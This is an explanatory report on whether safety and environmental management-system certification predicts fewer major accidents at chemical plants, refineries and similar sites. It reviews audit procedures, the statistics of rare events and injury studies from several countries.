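# Does management-system certification predict control of rare, severe failures in high-hazard industries?

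## What a management-system certificate says, and what it leaves out

A management system is the set of policies, roles, procedures, records and reviews that an organisation uses to manage something such as safety, quality or its effect on the environment. Companies that run refineries, chemical plants, mines, ships and airlines usually have several. Many also pay for certification, in which an outside body audits a system and, if satisfied, states in writing that it meets a named standard. Customers ask for these certificates, and investors, insurers and regulators sometimes take them as a sign that a company controls its hazards.

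Outsiders can use injury records to check how well a certified company controls everyday hazards. Its control of major accidents, such as explosions, large toxic releases and dam collapses, is harder to check. These accidents can kill many people or do lasting damage, but they are so rare that a badly run plant may go decades without one. Outsiders therefore rely on documents to judge whether a company is likely to have one. How far they can rely on a certificate depends first on what the auditor examined.

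### Plan, do, check, act

Most management-system standards are based on the plan-do-check-act cycle. The company works out what could go wrong and plans what to do about it, carries out the plan, checks whether it worked, and changes whatever did not.

The hazard behind a real accident can illustrate the loop. In May 2019 an explosion at AB Specialty Silicones, an American chemical company, killed four workers. *Mind the Gap* (Longley, Rantell and Patterson, 2022) attributes the explosion to the incorrect mixing of poorly labelled chemicals. The mixture gave off hydrogen, which escaped from unsealed vessels into the workplace and exploded.

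Suppose a similar plant has a management system that covers this hazard. At the planning stage, a team reviews the recipes to find ingredients that would react dangerously if someone confused them. It lists hydrogen release as a hazard, judges its likelihood and severity, and chooses controls, such as separate storage bays, a second person to confirm each ingredient, and a hydrogen detector with an alarm. The last two are critical controls, meaning specific equipment or actions whose failure would let a major accident happen or grow worse. In the "Do" stage, the plant buys the detector, trains the operators and makes someone responsible for calibration. In the "Check" stage, it counts the batches that went ahead without the second person, logs the calibrations, and sends an internal auditor to compare the written procedure with what operators do on the night shift.

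These results go to a management review, where senior managers consider them alongside incidents and overdue repairs. If the night shift skips the second check because it is a person short, a manager with a budget should learn about it at this review. In the "Act" step, the company corrects the problem by adding an operator or changing the process so that it no longer needs the check, then reviews the original risk assessment.

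Every later step depends on identifying the hazards first. If nobody lists hydrogen release as a hazard, there will be no detector to calibrate and no check to record as missed, so the figures that reach the management review will include no sign of the problem.

### The standards and their editions

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes the best-known management-system standards. ISO 9001 covers quality, which means consistently meeting customers' requirements. ISO published a new edition on 16 September 2026, and Global ACI (2026), the international association of the bodies that approve certifiers, has set a three-year transition from the 2015 edition. ISO 14001 covers environmental management, and its new edition dates from 15 April 2026, according to ANSI, the American standards institute. DNV, a large certification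 company, describes the revision as mostly clarification, with new requirements deliberately limited, so older research on ISO 14001 still concerns largely the same standard. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard for AI.

Companies long used OHSAS 18001, whose last edition came out in 2007, as their standard for health and safety at work. *ISO OHSMS standard going forward* (Dunmire, 2013) reported the start of an ISO project to replace it, which led to ISO 45001 in 2018. That edition is still in force. A draft successor came out in June 2026, according to SGS's *ISO 45001:2027 key updates and transition guidance*, and BSI, the British standards body, expects the final text in 2027.

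Responsible Care is the chemical industry's own programme, which the American Chemistry Council launched in 1988 and makes compulsory for its members. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) describe in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* how the programme came to require outside auditors. From 1996 peers reviewed members' systems, but these reviews were not audits and did not identify breaches of regulations. Since 2005 members have had to obtain third-party certification and renew it every three years. They can choose between two versions. The Responsible Care Management System (RCMS), adopted in 2003, is a standalone system. RC14001, which dates from 2000 and whose 2015 edition Longley and colleagues cite, combines Responsible Care with ISO 14001 and suits companies that need the ISO certificate anyway.

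### How a company gets its certificate

Certifiers also have a standard to follow, ISO/IEC 17021-1. The Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry, ISS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2015), shows that the 2015 edition was still the published one at its latest review stage, in March 2026. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a set of training slides from an American accreditation body, goes through the procedure clause by clause.

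To apply for certification, a company states the scope it wants and lists its sites, processes and relevant legal obligations. The certifier then sets the scope and criteria of the audit after discussing them with the company. A certificate may therefore cover only some of a company's sites, and where several sites do the same work, the certifier may visit only a sample of them. The auditors must state whether the scope is appropriate, which gives some protection against a company leaving out its most dangerous unit.

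The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors review the documented system, check that the company plans and carries out internal audits and management reviews, and decide whether it is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview people, watch work and read records on site. They examine only a sample, and their report must include a disclaimer about the sampling. The company knows the dates in advance and learns the auditors' names in time to object to one of them. A guide normally accompanies each auditor around the plant.

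When the auditors find that the company has not met a requirement, they record a nonconformity and the evidence for it, but they may not suggest the cause or the solution. The company analyses the cause and proposes a correction, which the certifier reviews. Before granting certification, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformities. For minor ones, it need only accept the company's plan. If it cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage. People who did not take part in the audit make the final decision on certification.

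The certificate is then valid for three years. Surveillance audits follow at least once a calendar year, the first within twelve months of the certification decision, and a recertification audit in the third year starts the cycle again.

Accreditation bodies, usually one per country, check the certifiers' competence. IAF (2021), then the accreditation bodies' international forum, pointed out that accreditation is not mandatory in many countries and that lacking it does not by itself make a certifier disreputable. (Global ACI took over the forum's role on 1 January 2026, according to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*.) A careful reader therefore looks up a certificate's scope and the certifier's accreditation before asking what the audit examined.

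### Conformity to what

Under the certifiers' rules, as IAS sets them out, the auditor checks the company against both the standard and the processes and documents that the company developed for itself. Because the standards have to fit a shipping line as well as a paint factory, they leave most of the content to the company. It has to identify its hazards, set objectives and monitor its progress, but it largely decides which hazards and objectives to include. The auditor has to judge whether the system is effective, but "effective" here means that the company can reasonably expect to achieve the objectives it has specified.

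Neither ISO 14001 nor ISO 45001 sets a maximum accident rate for companies. According to the final draft of the new ISO 14001, in iTeh Standards' *Environmental management systems*, the standard does not state specific environmental performance criteria. IAF and ISO put the same point first in an older joint list of what accredited certification to ISO 14001 does not mean. Auditors look at how the company keeps track of its legal duties and how it performs against them, but a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit", according to a note in the rulebook that IAS's slides repeat.

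Auditors do more than read documents. In Stage 2 they examine the operational control of the company's processes, and an auditor who comes across an immediate and significant danger must report it to the company. An auditor can also find that the hazard identification itself falls short of the standard. In the imaginary silicones plant, a good auditor might ask why the risk assessment covers forklift trucks at length and never mentions hydrogen, but only if they knew that those ingredients can make hydrogen.

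### Occupational safety and process safety

Managing forklifts and managing hydrogen belong to different branches of safety work. Occupational safety is the prevention of ordinary workplace injuries and illnesses, which in a silicones plant include falls from ladders, strained backs, splashes in the eye and collisions with trucks. Process safety is the prevention of major accidents by keeping hazardous materials and energy contained. In the same plant, it involves knowing which chemicals react, sealing vessels, ventilating the building and detecting gas. The two overlap, since poor labelling can cause a burned hand or an explosion, but they require different expertise and produce different evidence. A plant can lower its injury rate for years by buying better gloves and ladders without changing the chance of an explosion. Kerin's *Managing Process Safety*, a chapter of the Australian safety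 profession's reference work, has an appendix that compares the management systems for the two fields.

ISO 45001 developed out of occupational safety. Its stated purpose, according to Genorma's *ISO/AWI 45001*, is to prevent work-related injury and ill health. That includes explosions that kill workers, so a company cannot properly leave explosions out of its management system. However, Longley and colleagues, two of whom worked in safety at chemical and pharmaceutical manufacturers, write that ISO 45001 auditors are seldom specialists in process safety, and that their audits do not go far into how a company manages it. They are well placed to know, but they are reporting their experience and give no survey or count of auditors' qualifications.

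The law does not always cover what a certificate leaves out. AB Specialty Silicones had no process safety management programme at the time of the explosion. The two main American federal rules on process safety did not require one, because the company held less than the threshold quantities of the listed chemicals. Longley and colleagues see the same weakness in Britain, where the regulator lacks the resources to oversee smaller hazardous sites as closely as the largest ones.

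They propose a separate, certifiable ISO standard for process safety. It would take its technical elements, such as process hazard analysis, asset integrity and management of change, from industry bodies' existing guidance and apply the plan-do-check-act cycle to each. Large customers would then prefer certified suppliers, as many already do with ISO 14001, which would put pressure on small sites that inspectors seldom reach. Responsible Care already has a process safety code, but they think it puts off the sites that most need it because a company must also adopt the programme's other codes. They estimated that a first British specification would cost about £100,000, or £10,000 from each of ten companies.

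The proposal would bring in auditors who know the subject, but the new standard, like those it is modelled on, would still set no specific criteria for process safety design or performance. The argument from supply chains also relies on the success of ISO 14001. The authors mostly assert that success rather than demonstrate it, and they concede that it depends crucially on the quality of the audits.

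No standalone ISO process safety standard appears to have been started since. The closest is ISO/DIS 29501 (ISO, 2026), a draft on "operating management systems" for the oil, gas, petrochemical and lower-carbon energy industries. It lists process safety incidents among the risks to manage, alongside market changes, security threats and community grievances. The companion draft on assessment, ISO/DIS 29502 (ISO, 2026), describes the framework as "discipline agnostic". It lets a company assess itself, invite a customer or partner to do so, or bring in a third party, and grades the result on five levels of maturity. Public comment on the main draft ran until 15 April 2026, according to *ISO/DIS 29501* (2026), a notice from DIN, the German standards body. The revision of ISO 45001 itself seems to have a different focus. The additions to hazard identification that DNV highlights in the new draft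 include remote work, digital platforms, psychosocial hazards and climate change.

### Three senses of "predict"

A certificate can predict safety in more than one way, and people who argue about it often have different ways in mind.

Certified sites may have been safer to begin with. Well-run companies find certification easier because they already do most of what the standard requires, so more of them apply. This selection effect can help an insurer choose between a certified plant and an uncertified one, even if the audit changed nothing at either. The effect may not last, because once every large customer insists on a certificate, careless companies get one too and the difference in safety between certified and uncertified sites shrinks.

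Certification may also make a site safer than it would otherwise have been, because preparing for the audit uncovers problems or because the yearly visits keep managers attentive. A regulator considering compulsory certification needs evidence of this treatment effect. Selection and treatment can operate together, so a simple comparison of certified with uncertified sites cannot separate them. Li and colleagues tried to isolate the treatment effect for Responsible Care and found no significant effect on accidents.

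The remaining possibility is that certification works as a threshold, excluding the worst operators but providing little information about the rest. In an invented population of 100 plants, ten have a 1 per cent chance of a major accident each year and the other ninety have a 0.1 per cent chance, so the average is 0.19 per cent. If none of the ten could get a certificate and all of the ninety did, the average among certified plants would be 0.1 per cent, roughly half the average for all plants. Knowing that a plant was certified would then be useful, although the certificate would not help to rank the ninety.

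A threshold works only if the ten don't apply, fail the audit, or improve enough to leave the group. The procedure is designed to help applicants pass. They know the audit dates in advance, and they can correct what the auditor finds and still receive the certificate. That is reasonable if the auditor finds the problems that matter. But a plant that has overlooked its worst hazard will have tidy records on all the others, and whether it passes may depend on whether the auditor knows enough chemistry to recognize the missing hazard.

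## How hard it is to test a safety signal against rare events

To find out whether certified sites have fewer major accidents, researchers have to compare them with uncertified sites. The comparison requires enough major accidents to distinguish a real difference from chance, but even national databases contain few. The problem is clearest in the American chemical industry, where regulators have collected accident histories since the 1990s.

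### How often serious accidents happen

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), under its Risk Management Program (RMP), requires sites that hold more than a set quantity of any of 140 toxic or flammable substances to file a plan and a list of their accidents over the previous five years. Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2007), in _Linking OII and RMP*Info Data_, a study of whether injury rates predict chemical accidents, tabulated the first filings, from 15,219 facilities. Between 1996 and 2000, 2.0 per cent of them (about 300) had at least one accident that caused major property damage, an evacuation or an order to shelter indoors, environmental damage or a death. Only 0.11 per cent, or about 17 facilities, reported a death. Spread evenly over the five years, those rates are 1 in 250 facilities a year for the broader group and about 1 in 4,500 for deaths.

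Even the 2.0 per cent overstates how often major accidents, as this report defines them, occur, since $100,000 of damage was enough to count as major. It is also an average across very different sites, with farm suppliers, water and irrigation systems and sewage works making up half of the filings. In later data from EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2022), 3 per cent of 12,855 facilities had a reportable accident of any kind between 2016 and 2020, but the figure was 6 per cent in chemical manufacturing and 23 per cent in petroleum and coal products, which is mostly refining. If refineries seek certificates more often than farm suppliers do, certified sites will have more accidents on average, however good the certificates are. The review *Drivers of accident preparedness and safety* found that accidents were also more common at more hazardous sites and at sites whose parent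 companies had more debt relative to equity. A fair comparison has to adjust for all these differences, and each adjustment leaves fewer comparable sites.

Recent American counts differ on the trend. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to loosen the rules of the Risk Management Program (RMP), reports that RMP facilities had 147 accidents in 2014 and 81 in 2023, while the number of facilities fell only from 12,396 to 11,510. The drop in accidents is too large to be due to chance, but Earthjustice, an environmental law group, objects that EPA's count misses incidents that facilities reported later.

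The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, keeps a separate database of releases that cause a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage, as its *Incident Report Rule Form* explains. The database includes sites outside the RMP. PCI's *Reported Chemical Accidents Rise 60% Since 2021* (2026), an article in a coatings-industry magazine, counted 133 such releases in 2025, up from 83 in 2021. The number with a death or serious injury rose from 60 to 91. Inside Climate News' *Chemical Accidents Rise, Analysis Shows, as Trump Administration Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* reports 103 fatal accidents between April 2020 and May 2026, about 17 a year. Some of the rise may reflect better compliance with a reporting rule that took effect only in 2020. A CSB investigator described reporting as "at an all-time high", according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety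 Board says reporting rule is yielding lessons learned*.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) lists 62 major accidents from 2019 to 2022 among about 11,000 EU sites. That is 15 or 16 a year, or roughly one a year for every 700 sites. The report's conclusion gives 22 a year, apparently because it adds 24 near misses and one other event. The count of 62 leaves out accidents still under investigation, which may be why it includes only six from 2022, compared with 24 from 2021.

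### What a clean record proves

Companies often point to years without a major accident. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of site-years it covers (one site-year is one site operating for one year).

Suppose that every site has the same chance p of a major accident each year, and that one year's luck does not affect the next. The chance of getting through n site-years without an accident is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5 per cent and solve for p:

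(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

If no events occur in n site-years, the 95 per cent upper bound on the yearly risk, p, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small.

If a plant has run for 30 years without a major accident, we can conclude only that its risk is probably below about 10 per cent a year. A company with 20 plants and no major accidents in a decade has 200 site-years of data, which lowers the bound to 1.5 per cent. That is still almost four times the average yearly rate of serious accidents in the RMP data, so the company could be much worse than average and still have had no major accidents.

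Regulators and neighbours care about far smaller risks. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, an industry of 10,000 plants would average one major accident a year. Ruling out a risk that high takes about 30,000 accident-free site-years, or 1,500 years for the company with 20 plants. Pooling many companies helps less than it seems to, because a group whose risk is well below that level can easily fail the test. If the group's true risk were half as large, at 1 in 20,000, it would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 site-years without an accident.

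### How many sites a comparison needs

A comparison between certified and uncertified sites does not require a clean record, but it does require a large sample. The usual design accepts a 5 per cent chance of announcing a difference when there is none (a two-sided test) and aims for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. That second figure is the study's power. If p₁ is the share of uncertified sites that have an accident and p₂ is the share of certified ones, the number of sites needed in each group is approximately:

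n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If certification halved the five-year rate of serious accidents from 2.0 to 1.0 per cent, a study would need about 2,300 sites in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. The calculation is (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. Detecting a halving of the death rate, from 0.11 to 0.055 per cent, would take about 43,000 sites in each group.

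The table applies the formula to several outcomes. The first three rows use rates from Elliott and colleagues, and the last two use EPA's rates for 2016 to 2020.

| Outcome over five years | Share of facilities | Needed in each group to detect a halving | Facilities in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, all RMP facilities | 0.11% | 43,000 | 15,219 |
| Serious damage, evacuation or death, all RMP facilities | 2.0% | 2,300 | 15,219 |
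| Injury from a chemical accident, all RMP facilities | 3.6% | 1,300 | 15,219 |
| Any reportable accident, chemical manufacturing | 6% | 750 | 1,631 |
| Any reportable accident, petroleum and coal products | 23% | 165 | 177 |

A study of deaths would need more than five times as many facilities as the database holds. Refineries have accidents often enough that a study would need only 165 in each group, but there are too few refineries to fill both groups. Chemical manufacturing has barely enough sites, and only if half of them are certified and the researchers count every reportable accident, including minor ones.

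In both worked cases, the required sample produces about 47 accidents in one group and 23 in the other. A quick way to judge a study is therefore to check how many accidents it includes before checking how many sites. Twelve accidents are too few to settle much, even in a study of ten thousand sites.

These figures are also optimistic because the formula assumes two groups of equal size that differ only in certification, and a halving of the event rate as the effect to detect. Few safety measures can be expected to have an effect that large, and the required sample rises steeply as the effect shrinks.

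### What a certificate adds to an estimate

An insurer or a neighbour can make use of a selection effect as well as a treatment effect. Bayes' rule shows how far a certificate should change their estimate of the risk at a particular site:

P(accident | certified) = P(certified | accident) × P(accident) / P(certified)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose that the starting estimate, or base rate, is the 2.0 per cent five-year rate, that half of all sites are certified, and that certified sites have a 20 per cent lower risk than the others. Of 10,000 sites, 200 will have a serious accident, of which about 89 will be certified and 111 uncertified. The chance that a site with an accident was certified is thus 89/200, or 44.5 per cent, and the rule gives a risk of 0.445 × 0.02 / 0.5, or about 1.8 per cent, for a certified site. The same calculation gives 2.2 per cent for an uncertified site.

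Knowing whether sites are certified might help an insurer that covers 1,000 of them, since it would expect 18 accidents in five years if all were certified and 22 if none were. For someone living beside one plant, the risk is practically the same either way. A site's industry is far more informative. On EPA's figures, learning that a site makes petroleum or coal products raises the five-year chance of a reportable accident from 3 per cent to 23 per cent.

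A certificate is even less informative when nearly every site has one. If 90 per cent of sites were certified and the 20 per cent difference remained, the risk at a certified site would be 1.95 per cent, barely below the average. The risk at an uncertified site would be 2.4 per cent, so the lack of a certificate would be more informative than having one.

A 20 per cent difference would also be very hard to confirm. Detecting 1.8 against 2.2 per cent with the usual statistical power requires about 15,600 sites in each group. A study that split the entire RMP database evenly between the two groups would have about a 50 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

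### Reading a null result

A small study will usually find no statistically significant difference, called a null result, whether certification works or not. A null result from a small study is therefore little evidence that certification does nothing, though people often read it that way.

Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that certification halves the rate of fatal accidents and that it has no effect. A study of deaths across the whole RMP database would find no significant effect about 78 per cent of the time if certification halved the rate, and 95 per cent of the time if it did nothing. A null result should therefore raise the reader's confidence in "no effect" from 50 per cent to only 95/(95 + 78), or 55 per cent. A null result from a study with 80 per cent power would raise it to 83 per cent.

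An EPA rulemaking shows how easily a comparison of accident rates can mislead when accidents are rare. In 2019 the agency dropped a requirement for refineries, chemical plants and paper mills to study safer technologies. It relied on data from New Jersey and Massachusetts, which had similar rules but whose accident rates had fallen more slowly than the national rate. Three years later EPA accepted that the comparison was inconclusive. New Jersey had only about 80 regulated facilities and between zero and four accidents a year, including zero to two in refining and chemicals. If the state's true average had stayed at two accidents a year, chance alone would have produced between zero and four accidents in about 95 per cent of years. New Jersey officials added that a state with stricter reporting rules may simply record more of its accidents.

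EPA restored a version of the requirement in 2024. In February 2026 it proposed removing the requirement again for existing plants, citing cost and the lack of specific data showing that such rules reduce accidents. Those data are lacking, but with accident counts this low they would probably be lacking even if the rules worked well. The proposal also cites the national decline in accidents up to 2023. Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Risk Management Programs* (2026) points out that those figures predate the measures and so cannot be used to judge them. Deciding whether to regulate without proof means choosing who should bear the uncertainty, and that choice cannot be made from the accident counts alone.

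The confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data, is a better guide than the word "significant". Suppose a study compares 2,300 certified sites with 2,300 uncertified ones, and each group has 46 serious accidents. The confidence interval for the certified group's relative risk runs from about a third lower to about 50% higher. This result is enough to reject the claim that certification prevents most accidents, but not the claim that it prevents a quarter of them. The finding that Responsible Care had no significant effect needs the same check.

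Small studies can also exaggerate the effect of certification. With 500 sites in each group and ten accidents among the uncertified sites, the difference is statistically significant only if the certified sites have two accidents or fewer, an apparent reduction of at least 80 per cent. If certification actually halves the risk, a study with these numbers will either find no significant difference or overstate the reduction.

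### Counting smaller events

Researchers can make up for the shortage of severe events by also counting milder ones. Elliott and colleagues combined several kinds of harm because an association is easier to detect when the outcome is common. In the table, a study of injuries from chemical accidents needs about 1,300 sites in each group, compared with 43,000 for a study of deaths.

Mild events can dominate the total. *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule* (Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues, 2007) followed 10,446 facilities that filed in both 1999–2000 and 2004–2005. Their overall accident rate fell significantly between the two rounds, mainly because fewer accidents injured employees and contractors. Accidents with consequences beyond the site boundary did not decline, so the lower overall rate was not evidence that the plants had become safer for people living nearby.

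Lesser events are a reasonable substitute for disasters when they have the same causes. A flammable gas leak that disperses harmlessly may have the same cause as one that ignites, such as a corroded pipe, so a measure that reduces leaks should also reduce explosions. The argument is much weaker for falls and strained backs, the events companies count most carefully.

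## Certified sites and everyday injuries

A factory with a few hundred workers usually records several injuries a year, so researchers can compare injuries at certified and uncertified sites without the decades of data they would need to compare explosions. These comparisons provide the best evidence in favour of certification. Most of them cover OHSAS 18001, because its successor, ISO 45001, has existed only since 2018 and injury data take years to accumulate.

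### The American injury records

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) matched confidential data from some of the world's largest certifiers, on the American sites they had certified to OHSAS 18001, with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' injury figures for individual workplaces from 1995 to 2016. Martin Cottam, chair of ISO's committee on health and safety at work, said of an earlier draft that ten certifiers had supplied just over 1,300 certifications (*ISO 45001*, a 2022 podcast by the certification company LRQA). The Bureau surveys nearly 230,000 workplaces a year, and private employers must respond by law. Some earlier researchers had figures only for whole companies, which may have certified only one plant in ten.

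Sites that went on to get a certificate were already safer than comparable ones. In the draft, each additional injury or illness at a site was associated with 21 per cent lower odds of certification over the next two years, and each additional case that led to lost working time with 36 per cent lower odds. Because of this selection effect, a buyer who chose a certified supplier would, on average, have chosen a safer workplace.

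Testing whether certification itself prevents injuries requires removing the selection effect. Viswanathan and colleagues first matched certified sites with uncertified ones by propensity score, which is a site's estimated probability of getting certified given its recorded characteristics. They then compared how injuries changed in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose injuries at a certified plant fall from 5.0 to 3.2 per 100 workers, while injuries at similar uncertified plants fall from 6.0 to 4.8. The uncertified plants improved by 20 per cent, so the certified plant would probably have reached 4.0 without certification. Its actual rate is 20 per cent below that, and only this difference counts as the effect of certification.

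They estimate by this method that certification reduced all injury and illness cases by 20 per cent, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24 per cent. The estimate assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without certification. That could be wrong if, for example, a new plant manager who cares about safety both applies for the certificate and reduces injuries by other means, because matching on past records cannot account for the manager's appointment.

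The draft also reported some reduction in the most severe cases, but Cottam called that result "rather imprecise". Even in the largest dataset of its kind, the evidence is already weak for cases much less severe than the destruction of a plant.

### Recorded injuries

All these figures count injuries that employers recorded, and an employer can improve them without preventing any accidents. If a worker with an injured hand spends a week on desk duty instead of at home, the employer records one fewer lost-time injury. In the American results, cases with a transfer or restriction fell by 24 per cent at certified sites, but they should have risen if those sites had merely moved injured workers to lighter jobs. Certified sites may still have left some injuries unrecorded.

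Several Canadian provinces run a Certificate of Recognition programme, in which employers who pass a voluntary audit of their safety management system pay lower insurance premiums. McLeod and Macpherson (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification*, matched 14,377 certified firms in Alberta with 11,338 uncertified ones and also used difference-in-differences. Certification reduced lost-time injuries by 14 per cent, but it reduced disabling injuries, a wider category that includes workers moved to lighter duties, by only 3 per cent. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from moving injured workers to lighter duties, which is good for the workers and the insurer but is weak evidence that certified firms control hazards better.

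The effect also varied by industry. According to the Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019), McLeod's team found it among oil and gas firms in British Columbia but not in Alberta. The team also looked at audit scores in British Columbia's construction industry, where a firm needs at least 80 per cent to pass. Firms that scored 96 per cent or more had clearly lower injury rates than firms that only just passed. Six of the audit's 14 elements, most notably hazard assessment and incident investigation, accounted for most of the difference. An outsider can learn from a certificate only that the firm passed, not the scores that the auditor has.

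### Safer before the audit

The main evidence that certification does not itself reduce accidents comes from Denmark. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) used national registers to compare 805 workplaces that became certified with 12,297 similar ones that did not. The certified group already had 14 per cent fewer severe accidents two years before certification, and had 15 per cent fewer three years after it. Reportable accidents as a whole did not fall either.

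Dyreborg and colleagues leave open whether safer workplaces choose to get certified or workplaces improve while preparing for the audit. The timing favours the first explanation. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance*, cite earlier research estimating that preparation takes six to 18 months, so most of the Danish workplaces had probably not started two years before certification. The certified workplaces may well have worked harder at safety than others for a long time. In *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts*, a survey of 4,202 Danish workplaces, certified workplaces reported more systematic safety work, though the workplaces scored themselves.

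*Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) lists the Danish result as a 15 per cent reduction, next to the American 20 to 24 per cent, but nearly all of the 15 per cent difference existed before certification.

The Danish and American findings conflict less than they seem to. The Danish estimates have wide confidence intervals (from 2 to 24 per cent fewer severe accidents before certification, and from 3 to 25 per cent fewer after it). If the two estimates are treated as independent, the change between them could be a fall or a rise of up to about a sixth. Certification may therefore have had a modest effect on severe accidents in Denmark that the study was too small to detect. In both countries, workplaces that became certified were already safer beforehand, and this finding matters more to an outsider who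 only wants to know which workplaces are safer.

### Evidence on ISO 45001

No one appears yet to have followed sites before and after ISO 45001 certification the way Viswanathan and colleagues did for OHSAS 18001. The largest comparison is Italian and covers 2017 to 2021, when companies were moving from the old standard to the new one. Inail, the national insurer for accidents at work, and Accredia, the national accreditation body, compared about 26,000 certified companies with a corresponding set of uncertified ones in *The effectiveness of accredited certifications for occupational health and safety management systems* (2024). Accidents were 14 to 41 per cent less frequent at the certified companies, depending on the industry. Inail and Accredia put the average at 22.6 per cent, with the largest difference in chemicals, and found accidents 29.2 per cent less severe overall.

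These differences are large and come from a large population, but selection may explain some or most of them, as in Denmark. Both publishers also have an interest in the result, since Accredia approves the certifiers and Inail gives companies money to adopt the systems. *Enhancing OSH Performance* also compares organisations with and without ISO 45001, and reports lower injury rates and fewer deaths at those that have it.

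Sivaraj and colleagues published the newest outcome study with a stronger design in July 2026. It covers a different scheme, an Ontario programme that pays firms a premium rebate as they complete safety topics. They matched each of 1,680 participating firms with a non-participant and followed them for up to four years. Lost-time injuries did not fall significantly overall. Once the researchers excluded COVID-19 claims, injuries fell by 9 per cent among firms that joined in the first months and by 11 per cent among those that joined later. The fall was 19 per cent in manufacturing, while construction and healthcare showed no significant effect. Lafuente and Abad (2018), in *Analysis of the relationship between the adoption of the OHSAS 18001*, found a similar split between manufacturing and construction in Spain. Sivaraj and colleagues suggest that factories benefit more because they are larger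 and their work changes less from day to day. They add that firms may have learned to handle claims better, which is the same problem as in Alberta.

### More deaths at certified Spanish firms

An older Spanish study seems to show that certified firms had fewer minor accidents and more fatal ones. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) analysed a government survey, published in 2010, of 5,147 firms, 1,898 of them certified.

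| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, with time off work | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.586 | 0.046 |

Only the difference in fatal accidents was statistically significant. Taken at face value, it means workers at certified firms were more than twelve times as likely to die in an accident.

The first reason to doubt this is the mix of industries. About 45 per cent of the construction firms were certified, against 29 per cent in public administration and education, and construction had eight times as many minor accidents per employee. Across 51 industries, the share of certified firms rose with the rates of minor and serious accidents. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues suggest that firms in dangerous trades face more pressure to show that they take safety seriously, and that some of them adopt the standard mainly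 for appearance. This is compatible with the American finding that safer sites get certified, because dangerous industries may seek certificates more often while the safer sites within each industry get them. In the Spanish chemical industry, certified firms had 42 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and uncertified firms had 77. However, the certified firms were also larger, and larger firms had fewer minor accidents per employee across the survey.

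Firm size also affects the comparison of deaths. The significance test ranks firms by accident rate, but nearly all firms had no deaths, so for fatal accidents it mostly compares how many firms in each group had at least one. A firm with 500 workers is more likely to have a death than an equally safe firm with five.

The averages give every firm equal weight, so one death at a very small firm can change them substantially. A death at a firm of two people gives a rate of 500 per 1,000, which adds 0.26 to the average for the 1,898 certified firms, almost half the gap between certified and uncertified firms. Something like this may have happened in the survey's category of "other social and personal activities", which has a fatal accident rate of 1.341, about ten times that of construction. A single death at a two-person firm would give the category's 374 firms an average of 1.337. That firm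 would have to be certified, since the average for uncertified firms is too low to include it. A statistical model that adjusted for industry and size still linked certification with more deaths, but the model explained only 0.2 per cent of the variation in fatal accident rates.

The figures came from interviews in which managers reported the number of accidents over the previous two years and whether the firm was certified. The researchers checked the answers against outside records where they could. Even so, the number of certified firms looks too high. Lo and colleagues cite 56,251 OHSAS 18001 certificates worldwide in 2009. The survey oversampled large firms, but even if all the certified firms were large, its results would imply tens of thousands of certified companies in Spain alone. Some managers probably counted a safety system that no outside body had certified.

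Even if every answer were accurate, a single survey cannot show whether the accidents came before or after certification. A firm may have sought certification because someone had died. The Spanish figures therefore do not show that certification causes deaths or that it explains the lower rates of minor and serious accidents.

### Complexity and coupling

Lo and colleagues come closest to suggesting that certification helps most where disasters are most likely. They start from normal accident theory, developed in the 1980s by the sociologist Charles Perrow. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways (complexity) and which have so little slack between steps that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it (tight coupling). High reliability theory holds instead that organisations can prevent such accidents through constant attention and control.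 If that is right, a standard that strengthens control should be most valuable in complex, tightly coupled operations.

Lo and colleagues studied 211 listed American manufacturers that obtained their first OHSAS 18001 certificate between 1999 and 2011, and compared each with a group of similar uncertified firms. They measured safety by the number of violations of safety regulations per 10,000 employees. Two years before certification, the firms already had a much lower violation rate than their industries, 0.089 against 0.641. Over the next two years, as the firms prepared for the audit, they improved further relative to the comparison group. The improvement was greater at firms that spent more on research or had more employees relative to their assets, which the researchers used as measures of complexity. It also varied with the level of stock, which they used as a measure of coupling because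 they reasoned that a firm with little stock has little slack.

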